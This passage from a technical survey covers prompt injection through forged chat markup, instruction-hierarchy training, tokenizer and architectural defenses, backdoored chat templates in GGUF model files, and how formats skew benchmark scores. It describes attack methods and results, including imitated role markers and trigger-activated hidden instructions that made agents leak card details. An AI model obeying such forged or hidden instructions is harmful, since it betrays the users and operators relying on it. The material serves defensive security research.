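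Later work changed both the training method and the number of levels. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about the relationship between system and user instructions before it answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of levels and assigns them to passages instead of whole messages. Its benchmark marks each passage's privilege with tags written in ordinary characters, so an application using that notation would have to stop outsiders from writing the tags themselves.

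The most thorough tests of a successor come from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions that a short program could grade. For example, a system message might forbid a word while a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model write it. A second model wrote the lower-ranked messages and revised them after seeing which worked, so the attacks became harder as the trained model improved.

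Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections against agents, it rose from 44% to 100%. The trained model also did better against attacks that inserted a fake system message, which Guo and colleagues had held out of training. They then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations.

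The trained model handled conflicts between system and developer messages no better than before, at 86%. Its answers were also preferred slightly less often, beating those of the older model o1 in 66% of comparisons instead of 71%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, so a perfect score on a fixed set of injections is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

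Hierarchy training can also make forged roles more useful to attackers. If a model has learned to ignore tool results and obey users, an attacker gains more by making a tool result look like a user's message. *When Context Gets Root* concludes that correct labeling is a security requirement, because the model will give more influence to any text with a privileged label.

### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested how much a forged role strengthens a prompt injection. They placed malicious instructions in tool results, first as plain text with a line demanding attention, then with the same wording inside an imitation of the model's chat markup. The imitation made it look as if the tool result had ended and new turns had begun. They ran the tests on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, using AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel and Slack tasks.

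The table gives attack success rates for the six open-weight models.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, imitated markup | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, imitated markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
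| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on conflicts between roles, but it still obeyed about half of the AgentDojo injections written in imitated markup. It resisted nearly all of the plain-text injections, so testing it only on those would have greatly overstated its security.

Chang and colleagues also embedded the instruction in an invented conversation in which the user appears to explain and approve it. Written as plain text, this attack was less effective on InjecAgent than the simpler one, with an average success rate of 7.7%. With imitated markup the average rose to 52.3%, so the invented conversation worked mainly when the model mistook its turns for real ones.

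The attacks also disrupted legitimate work. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo's user tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain-text injection and 28.3% with imitated markup. Chang and colleagues measured how the models divided their attention between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Imitated markup raised the attacker's share from 49% to 68% in gpt-oss and from 47% to 54% in Qwen3.

#### Why Grok-2 hardly reacted

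Imitated markup barely affected Grok-2 on InjecAgent, and Chang and colleagues suggest that its template is the reason. Grok-2 separates turns with one light marker and names the speaker in ordinary words, so an imitated turn may carry less authority than one that copies the explicit role markers of Qwen3 or GLM-4.5.

This explanation fits only half the evidence. Grok-2's rate tripled on AgentDojo. Its 13-point increase was close to Llama 4's 16-point increase, even though Llama 4 has explicit markers. Chang and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so they could not isolate the template's effect. Testing the explanation would require training two copies of the same model, each with a different format.

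#### Transfer between models

An attack can work with markup that only resembles the target's. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity of two formats by comparing a model's internal representations of their role markers. On AgentDojo, attacks in another model's markup generally worked better the more that markup resembled the target's. Kimi K2's markup raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 from 17.5% to 47.0%, while Grok-2's raised it only to 19.2%. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 share ChatML's end-of-turn marker, which may account for part of the difference.

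On InjecAgent, injections written in another model's markup were often less effective than plain-text ones. Llama 4 followed 50.1% of plain-text injections but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's markup. An unfamiliar format can evidently make an injection look out of place.

The vendors of the study's three closed models, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't publish their markup, so Chang and colleagues used formats from open-weight models. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss's format raised GPT-4o's attack success rate from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised Grok-3's from 8.2% to 37.0%. With the format of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, Gemini's rate changed little on AgentDojo but rose from 1.4% to 20.2% on InjecAgent. Keeping a format secret therefore offers limited protection when the same company, or a competitor, publishes a similar one.

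### Control tokens or ordinary text

The right defense depends on how the tokenizer encoded the forged markers. If it turned them into control tokens, the operator can fix the tokenizer. If they remained ordinary text and the model obeyed them anyway, changing the tokenizer won't help.

Chang and colleagues ran their models through hosted APIs and do not report whether the injected markers became control tokens or remained ordinary text. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the markup left the attack more effective than plain text, which suggests that markers can work as ordinary text, although some would have survived intact. The results with markup from other model families are stronger evidence for this, because most of one family's markers are ordinary text to another family's tokenizer. However, replacing characters with lookalikes from other alphabets reduced the attack's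 effectiveness to about the level of plain text. This result is consistent with either explanation, because the replacement prevents a marker from becoming a control token but also makes it look very different to the model.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) measured the effect of role markers' text separately from the effect of encoding them as control tokens, in five open-weight models. Each model was given a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, with an added instruction to output a certain string. On average, the models obeyed that instruction 62.4% of the time when it had no markers, 92.8% when it had the model's real markers encoded as ordinary text, and 99.9% when the same markers were encoded as control tokens. Most of the increase came from the markers' text, and control tokens added only 7.1 points. With a differently worded instruction, control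 tokens added nothing.

The result changed when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
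| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Llama and Ministral followed the warning almost perfectly when the injected instruction had no markers, but almost never when control tokens made it look as if the user's message had ended. The warning covered only that message, so it no longer seemed to apply to the injected instruction. Encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the attack's success rate by about half in Llama and about three-quarters in Ministral. The change made no difference in gpt-oss-20b, which ignored the warning in every condition.

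Control tokens also made forged tool results more effective against Qwen3.8, one of two models on which Yang and colleagues could test them. Without the warning, Qwen3.8 followed 66.2% of instructions in forged tool results that used control tokens and 14.5% in those that used ordinary text. With the warning, it followed 53.4% and 0.7%. Ministral, the other model, almost never followed either version. Forging a tool result gave the attacker no advantage over leaving the instructions unmarked, though, since Qwen3.8 followed 89.9% of unmarked instructions when there was no warning.

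In these tests, the untrusted text was in a user message, and an attack succeeded if the model printed a harmless string. An agent that receives the same text as a tool result, or has to make a payment, might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that both encodings can be dangerous and that tokenizer fixes are most useful alongside other defenses.

### Inferring the role from style

Ordinary text can work because models also infer the speaker from how a passage sounds. Ye and colleagues measured this with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal state. They trained the probes to distinguish five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) using the same passages of web text in each role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

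In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the style of the passage affected the probe's result more than the role markers did. The probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when user markers surrounded the whole conversation.

The same thing happened with text written by users. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and relabeled the user's words as tool results. Across four open-weight models, the probes still assigned those words a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text. The same mismatch occurs in an ordinary prompt injection, where a web page contains a command that sounds like a user.

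These readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when its internal state least resembled the one user text produces, and 70% when the resemblance was greatest. Stating that a passage came from the user made the passage register more strongly as user text.

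Position similarly affects the system role. The further a token is from the start of the conversation, the less the model represents it as system text, and inserting new system markers didn't change this. The end of a long system message may therefore carry less authority than the beginning, even though both have the same label.

In Yang's experiment, Llama obeyed nearly twice as many forged turns when they used control tokens as when they used identical-looking text, so the encoding clearly affected its behavior. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside the model is therefore too strong as a general claim. The two studies agree about gpt-oss-20b, for which control tokens made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether larger models separate roles more cleanly remains open.

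Their results explain why a model can score well on known attacks and fail on new ones. A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as a tool result, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Resistance based on resemblance may not extend to new wording, and it can also make a model treat legitimate text as an attack. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a genuine system message that follows a tool result.

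### Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text

The most direct defense stops attackers from producing the exact tokens that mark roles. In the method that Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes, the software inserts the control tokens' IDs directly into the sequence and tokenizes the user's text separately, so nothing the user types can become a marker.

This guarantee depends on the software that assembles the sequence, so it may not hold when the same model runs with other software. Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenizers from popular models on a public repository, and every one converted a typed marker into the real control token. Ministral 3, a Mistral model, was also vulnerable in their experiments with standard tokenization.

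Many tokenizers have a setting meant to prevent the conversion, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it turned on. The setting covers only tokens the model's maker has registered as special, and makers often leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Among Qwen's tokenizers, 84.7% remained vulnerable, while those from Meta, Google and OpenAI were all protected.

An application can instead filter markers out of untrusted text before tokenization. Filtering damages legitimate content, such as a programmer's question about a chat template, and can even make attacks more successful. When Yang and colleagues replaced markers with a neutral placeholder, the rate at which Ministral followed forged tool results rose from 0% to 76.7%. Chang and colleagues showed that attackers can also evade a filter by altering the markers slightly.

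Yang and colleagues propose converting untrusted text to tokens with a copy of the tokenizer that has no entries for control tokens. The characters stay the same but always reach the model as ordinary text. They tried 16,415 variations of the markers, and none produced a control token. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 89.1% to 88.9%. On questions about text that contained markers, it rose from 8.5% to 59.9%, because the markers no longer interrupted the conversation.

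The method cannot stop a model from obeying text that merely resembles a marker. Without the warning in the system message, it even raised the average success rate of a forged system turn from 46.9% to 68.0%. Because the method turned the forged control tokens into ordinary text, the instruction stayed in the user's message instead of becoming a separate system turn, and some of the models were more likely to obey the user's message.

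### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ applies the idea of a prepared statement to language models. The application submits its instruction and the untrusted data separately. A front end puts reserved separators between them and removes any copies of the separators from the data. Chen and colleagues also train the model to ignore extra instructions in the data, using examples that contain them.

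StruQ's front end prevents exact forgeries of role markers, and its training teaches the model to ignore any instructions in the data. This makes StruQ simpler than an instruction hierarchy, which has more levels and can let a model follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one. It also makes StruQ a poor fit for an assistant whose user wants it to carry out instructions in a document.

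In tests on Llama and Mistral models, StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. On Llama, it also reduced the success rate of attacks that software had optimized for the model, from 97% to 9% for one method but only from 97% to 58% for a stronger one.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate channels but changes the training. It uses preference optimization to teach the model to favor the answer to the application's instruction over the answer to the injected one. This cut the success rates of optimized attacks to less than a quarter of their rates against StruQ.

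*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an independent re-evaluation, tested both methods with attacks designed for them. Because the front end removes the reserved separators, these attacks used ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly. The model may respond to any tokens close enough to the separators, including ones the filter doesn't recognize. This is another instance of the third premise, which holds even when attackers can't produce the reserved separators.

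### Marking every token as instruction or data

Role markers appear only at the edges of a message, so the model has to infer the role of each token in between. Architectural defenses instead label every token with its role. The serving software sets the label according to where the text came from and passes it to the model through the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, so nothing an attacker writes can change it. This addresses the second premise, since the role no longer depends only on signals in the text.

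Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned role signal to each token's embedding. Another method, ASIDE, uses distinct embeddings for instructions and data. Yang and colleagues compared three models that the developers of these methods had released, all trained from the same base model on the same examples.

| Test | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
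| Attack success: no markers | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success: forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly every attack, including the misspelled markers that no tokenizer can block. It also lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, which would be a large loss for most applications. ISE lost almost no accuracy but gave less protection, and it made the model more likely to obey an instruction without markers. The comparison covers one base model and fixed attacks, so it doesn't test either method against an attacker who adapts to it.

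Combining defenses did not always help. When Yang and colleagues added their tokenizer to the ISE model, the success rate of forged user turns fell from 26.0% to 2.0%, but that of forged system turns rose from 20.6% to 63.2%.

The model's maker has to train architectural marking into the model, and the serving engine has to track where each token came from, so operators can't add it to an existing model by changing the template. Like any defense based on roles, architectural marking would also fail if an application labeled a web page as an instruction.

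### Warnings, detectors and limits on tools

Developers who can't change the model often add warnings to the prompt or scan tool results for injections. Chang and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt-based defense on Qwen3 and Grok-3: marking tool results with delimiters, repeating the user's request, and warning the model about imitated markup. Against each defense, attacks in imitated markup still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks did with no defense. Two detectors reduced the success rate, but they discarded any flagged tool result entirely, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

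Limits on tools do not change any of the three premises, but they restrict what an attacker can gain from them. If the server enforces a limit such as Open Responses' "allowed_tools" setting, a forged instruction to use a forbidden tool fails even if the model treats it as coming from the user.

Such limits help less when the user's task requires the dangerous tool. A banking assistant that pays bills must be able to send money, and an injected instruction might change only the recipient. Wallace and colleagues suggest asking users to approve or reject certain actions, which would let a user who checks the details catch the change. They did not test how often users would check. None of the defenses in the ChatInject experiments limited what the tools could do.

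## Tampered templates in the model supply chain

A chat template writes the role markers in a model's prompt, so an attacker who controls the template does not have to imitate them. The template runs on every request, after the application sends its messages and before the model receives any input. It can also add text to the system turn, which models learn to obey over the user. Filters that screen a user's message usually run before rendering, so they don't check the text the template adds, and a log of the application's message list won't contain it.

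Many people who run open-weight models on their own hardware download them as GGUF files, which each contain a compressed model, its settings and its chat template. Fogel (2026) reports in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF. Third parties redistribute many of these models. Anyone can download a GGUF file, replace the template without changing the model, and upload the result.

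A tampered template can run commands on the computer that hosts the model, or it can change what the model says and does. Sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach, stops a template from running commands but not from giving the model instructions.

### Running code on the server

Without a sandbox, a Jinja template can reach parts of Python that run commands on the server. The library llama-cpp-python had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) until its developers patched it in version 0.2.72. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the library read the template from the GGUF file and rendered it without a sandbox to build each prompt. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10.

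Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, reported in April 2026 that SGLang's function for ranking documents by relevance rendered templates without a sandbox. CERT/CC recommended Jinja's built-in sandbox but got no response from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the maintainers fixed it.

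The Hacker News (2026) links both flaws to one in vLLM that didn't require a malicious model file, because vLLM let callers send their own template with a request. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* describes how a template designed to loop excessively could exhaust the server's processor time and memory and crash it. Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate because an attacker needs authenticated access or some other way to supply a template. OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) covers a related problem in vLLM versions from 0.5.5 up to 0.11.1, where template settings in a request could make the server unresponsive. A sandbox does little to prevent either attack, because it mainly limits what a template can access rather than how long it runs.

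### Hidden instructions to the model

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. In a template backdoor, the condition is typically a phrase in the user's message, called the trigger. When the trigger appears, the template adds an instruction to the system turn. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. The backdoor needs only loops and conditions, which a sandbox allows because legitimate templates such as Qwen3's also use them. Patching every code-execution flaw in a server therefore doesn't prevent this attack.

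*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated such a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Fogel works at Pillar Security, which sells software that detects malicious GGUF files and so has a commercial interest in the threat. Fogel then worked with Omer Hofman and other researchers at Fujitsu on *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026), which tested 18 open-weight models from seven families to see whether the attack worked more widely.

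The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions with each template, original and tampered, both with and without the trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, and 15% with the tampered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points on average and by no more than 6 in any model. Since an inactive backdoor leaves the rendered text unchanged, someone testing the model would notice nothing unless they used the trigger.

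In four model families, the backdoor did more damage to the largest model tested than to the smallest.

| Family | Smallest model | Accuracy with active backdoor | Largest model | Accuracy with active backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B | 19.2% | 70B | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 17.2% | 72B | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 67.6% | 8B | 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 11.0% | 27B | 4.6% |

Fogel suggests that models better at following instructions also follow hidden ones more reliably. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not test the cause. Two Mistral models of nearly the same size scored 2.6% and 29.2%.

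A second backdoor made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. It succeeded about 90% of the time when the address was visible, and 81% and 67% of the time in two disguised forms. The researchers repeated both tests on three of the models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed by less than 5% on average, which is unsurprising because all four engines render the template stored in the file.

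An independent study, *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect depends heavily on the task. It used a hidden instruction to make models put texts containing the trigger into a category chosen by the attacker. Llama-3.1-70B did so for 99.6% of texts in a test of positive and negative sentiment, but for only 35.6% of product reviews, which had six possible categories. Half of the sentiment texts already belonged in the chosen category, so Phi-3.5-mini's 47.0% on that test shows no effect. Wang and colleagues could not change the templates of closed models, so they put the instruction directly in the system prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed it at least 91% of the time on every task.

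### Backdoors in agents

A hidden instruction can redirect an agent's tool calls as well as change its answers. Fogel, Hofman and their colleagues tested this in 3,868 episodes on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with agents in fields such as finance and healthcare. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Model | AgentDojo, active backdoor | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, active backdoor |
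|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B usually did not carry out the attacker's goal, so the researchers' conclusion that template backdoors reliably hijack agents is too strong for that model. Its resistance was mostly accidental, however, and it rarely refused the hidden instruction outright. In 46% of the AgentDojo episodes where the attack failed, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

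The benchmarks' defenses against prompt injection did little, because they protect against instructions in tool results and other outside text, while the tampered template puts its instructions in the system turn. One defense cut the attack success rate for Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers separately ran a popular web-browsing agent on a mock online shop. In all four trials with an active backdoor, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally, so a customer would have seen nothing wrong.

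### How common tampering is

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search, carried out for the data company Splunk, for malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious. Some differed from the template shown on the model's web page, usually because the uploader had adapted the model for other software.

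*Canary*, a small audit project from 2026, reports 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty of them attempted to run code on the host and four contained hidden instructions. *Canary* describes its findings as cases to review, not verdicts. Some of the templates may be experiments. One of the four with hidden instructions is in a repository with "test" in its name, and security researchers have uploaded tampered models to see whether Hugging Face would catch them.

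Even if all 24 were real attacks, they would amount to about one template in 5,400, so tampering appears to have been rare. But these searches cover only public files on one platform, and a single popular file could reach many users. High download counts are weak evidence of safety, because people often trust a popular model when nobody has read its template.

### How the platforms responded

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malware and unsafe code. The researchers uploaded several models with template backdoors, saw no warning from the scans, and then removed the models. Wang and colleagues also found that the platform's checks missed their templates.

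Reading the template on Hugging Face's website was not a reliable check either. Fogel found in 2025 that when a repository contained several GGUF files, the site showed only the first file's template. A user could inspect that template and then download a different file with a tampered one.

Fogel reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, the company replied that the problem was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. At the time, its model search screen did not display templates, so users had to inspect the files some other way.

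Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers revised their paper. Pillar has released a free scanner for GGUF templates, and the researchers have published a tool that compares the templates in two files, but whoever downloads the model has to run these checks.

### Comparing a template with the original

The simplest check is to compare a downloaded template with the one the model's maker published. If they match exactly, nobody has tampered with the template since its release. If they differ, the researchers' tool shows which lines changed, and anyone who reads them would notice an added condition that inserts an instruction.

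A strict comparison with the original would also flag many legitimate templates, because companies add their own system instructions or safety rules and volunteers fix bugs, as in the Qwen3.6 template with 25 corrections. Someone has to read each changed template to decide whether the changes are harmless, and an operator who sees warnings constantly will probably start ignoring them.

The comparison would be more useful if each model family had one well-maintained template and developers made their changes through messages or settings instead of editing it. A mismatch would then be unusual enough to investigate. This would work only if the official templates were good enough to use unedited, and Qwen 3.8's is not, because it crashes on a common form of tool arguments.

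Platforms could make some progress now by having someone review each distinct template once, recording its digital fingerprint and recognizing later copies automatically. Fogel, Hofman and their colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files. In January 2026, Fogel had put the number at about 2,600. Reading a few thousand short programs is manageable, although new ones would keep arriving.

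Operators can also avoid the problem by serving the model with its maker's own template instead of the one in the GGUF file. This does not protect against tampering with the model itself.

### Scanning for suspicious logic

Automated scanners can look for the typical structure of a backdoor, which loops through the messages, checks the user's text for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. The researchers say that a scanner looking for this combination, together with suspicious wording, would have caught the tampered files in their two agent demonstrations, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expects a scan could disguise the code.

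False alarms are possible too, because legitimate templates such as Guigand's for Qwen also react to tags in users' messages and insert their own text.

When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 tampered templates, five times each, it identified them as malicious in only 15 of 200 checks. The hidden instructions were rules for classifying text, which can look like part of an ordinary task. Current models might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but they would still have to guess whether the deployer wanted the instruction there.

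### Signing and provenance

A digital signature would let software verify who published a template and that it has not changed since. GGUF files normally circulate without signatures or any record of who converted or modified them. Fogel wants model makers to sign their templates. If the maker signed the template separately from the model, that signature could remain valid after a volunteer converts the model, because compressing a model changes its file but need not change its template.

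Signatures also handle customization better than a strict comparison does. A company could sign its own modified template and set its servers to accept only templates signed by the company or the model's maker. But a signature doesn't show that a template is safe, since a malicious uploader could sign one too. Operators would still have to decide whose signatures to trust. The system would also need support from model makers, platforms and serving engines, and Fogel considers adoption a bigger obstacle than the technology.

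### Using the template as a safety control

Safety measures could also go in the template, since a user's messages cannot stop it from running. The researchers wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label it as untrusted. They tested these templates with and without a safety-oriented system prompt on one model from each of the seven families. The table shows how often each model refused 100 malicious requests taken from real jailbreaks.

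| Model | No added safety measures | System prompt | Safety template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Average | 61% | 67% | 69% | 73% |

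The researchers report an average improvement of 12.5% from using both measures, or about 12 percentage points in the table. The template alone accounts for about 8 points. The template made no difference to Mistral, and Llama refused less often with both measures than with either one alone. With only 100 requests per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The models refused almost none of the harmless requests, but these were simple factual questions that were unlikely to trigger a refusal. A better test would include harmless requests that resemble attacks, or that legitimately contain role markers, which the safety template would strip out.

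## Comparing evaluation results across formats and providers

Changing the chat template can change how often a model refuses, even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. A refusal rate, or any other benchmark score, therefore describes the whole system the evaluator ran, which includes the model, chat template, serving engine, output parser, generation settings and message history. Evaluators usually publish the score under the model's name alone.

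### How a faulty parser changes a score

Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, each task takes ten tool calls, and the parser misreads 5% of calls. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins a run, the parser reads all ten calls correctly in about 60% of runs (0.95^10), so the model scores about 48%. A weaker model that can solve 60% of the tasks would rank above it if its parser made no errors.

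Misread calls lower the score more on longer tasks. With 20 calls per task, only 36% of runs would avoid a misread call, and the score would fall to 29%. Retrying each misread call once would raise the score to 76%, provided the second attempt was no more likely to fail than the first. In practice, a parser may fail repeatedly on the same kind of call, which would concentrate the failures in a few tasks and leave the average score higher.

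In a safety test, the same fault makes the model look safer. If the model would complete 50% of a set of harmful ten-call tasks with a working parser, the faulty parser cuts the measured rate to 30%. The model itself is no safer, and anyone who deploys it with a working parser will get the 50% rate. An evaluator who looks only at completed attacks can't tell a refusal from a call that the software lost.

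### Same text, native format or best format

Evaluators disagree about what to hold constant when they compare models. One option is to give every model the same text, without chat markup. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, originally did this. In *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, a maintainer said the leaderboard ran chat models exactly like other models to make results as reproducible as possible. When a user objected that leaving out the tags used in fine-tuning might be unfair, the maintainer called it "a known limitation". The leaderboard added chat templates in 2024.

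Giving every model identical text makes sense when comparing chat models with base models, which have no chat format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to identify related models from their behavior, predicted relationships 1% to 3% more accurately when it left out the chat templates, which meant that chat and base models received their prompts in the same way.

Comparing two chat models on identical text can be unfair because it tests how well each handles an unfamiliar format. Asimov's Addendum gives the example of Llama-2, which scored 53.1% with a template and 46.29% without one. These figures probably come from Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), a community article that compared seven chat models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, with and without their templates. The article used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as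 writing 450 to 500 words, and averaged four accuracy measures to get each score.

Templates improved every score, with the largest gain, 39%, for Zephyr-7B. The article's confidence intervals extended roughly 3 to 4 points either side of each score, so Llama-2's gain of 6.8 points is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. IFEval also favors templates because it measures how well a model follows instructions in a chat. According to the article, the effect will probably vary across benchmarks.

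A second option is to give each model its native format, the one used in its post-training. The input then differs between models, but each model runs under the conditions its maker intended and users normally get. Native formats can also make published scores reproducible. Schmid, in *Evaluate LLMs using Evaluation Harness and Hugging Face TGI/vLLM*, applied the template for Llama 3.1 8B and got 80.3% on IFEval, close to Meta's reported 80.4%.

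A model's native format isn't always clear. The template distributed with gpt-oss may differ from OpenAI's specification, according to *Errors in chat template compared to spec*. Evaluators also have to decide whether a default system prompt is part of the format. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's preferences between models. The site at first ran open-weight models without system prompts, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

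The native format does not always give the highest score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered accuracy in all six models it tested, usually substantially, so it left the template out. Earlier code for a similar experiment had applied templates to three of its four models, so the two projects' baseline scores are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

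The third option is to try several formats and report each model's best result. This suits tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score caused by a poor format would be falsely reassuring. But trying more formats for one model tends to raise its best score, partly by luck. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which represent texts as numbers so that software can compare them. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts was enough to change the ranking.

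An evaluator also can't find the best format once and reuse it for every model. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the same prompt was best across models for only about 30% of the datasets. A fair comparison using each model's best format would allow every model the same number of attempts and choose the format on questions that don't count toward the score.

Each model's native format is the best default for ranking chat models because it reflects how people use them and gives the evaluator fewer ways to favor one model. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should instead search for the format in which it performs best, and report how long the search was.

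### Wording and scoring

The chat template controls only the structure around a question. The question's wording and the scoring method can matter as much. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that Sclar and colleagues (2024) moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks by changing the formatting of prompts but not their meaning.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, later tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts. They found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring, such as marking a correct answer wrong because the model used a synonym. They conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

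Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* supports this for one reasoning model. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with different prompts and temperature settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than the variation between repeated runs of a single setup.

However, evaluators still don't agree on how to score answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups that differed in the order of the options, the prompt and the scoring method. Some setups had the model write its answer, while others compared the probabilities it assigned to each option, a common method in evaluation software. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup.

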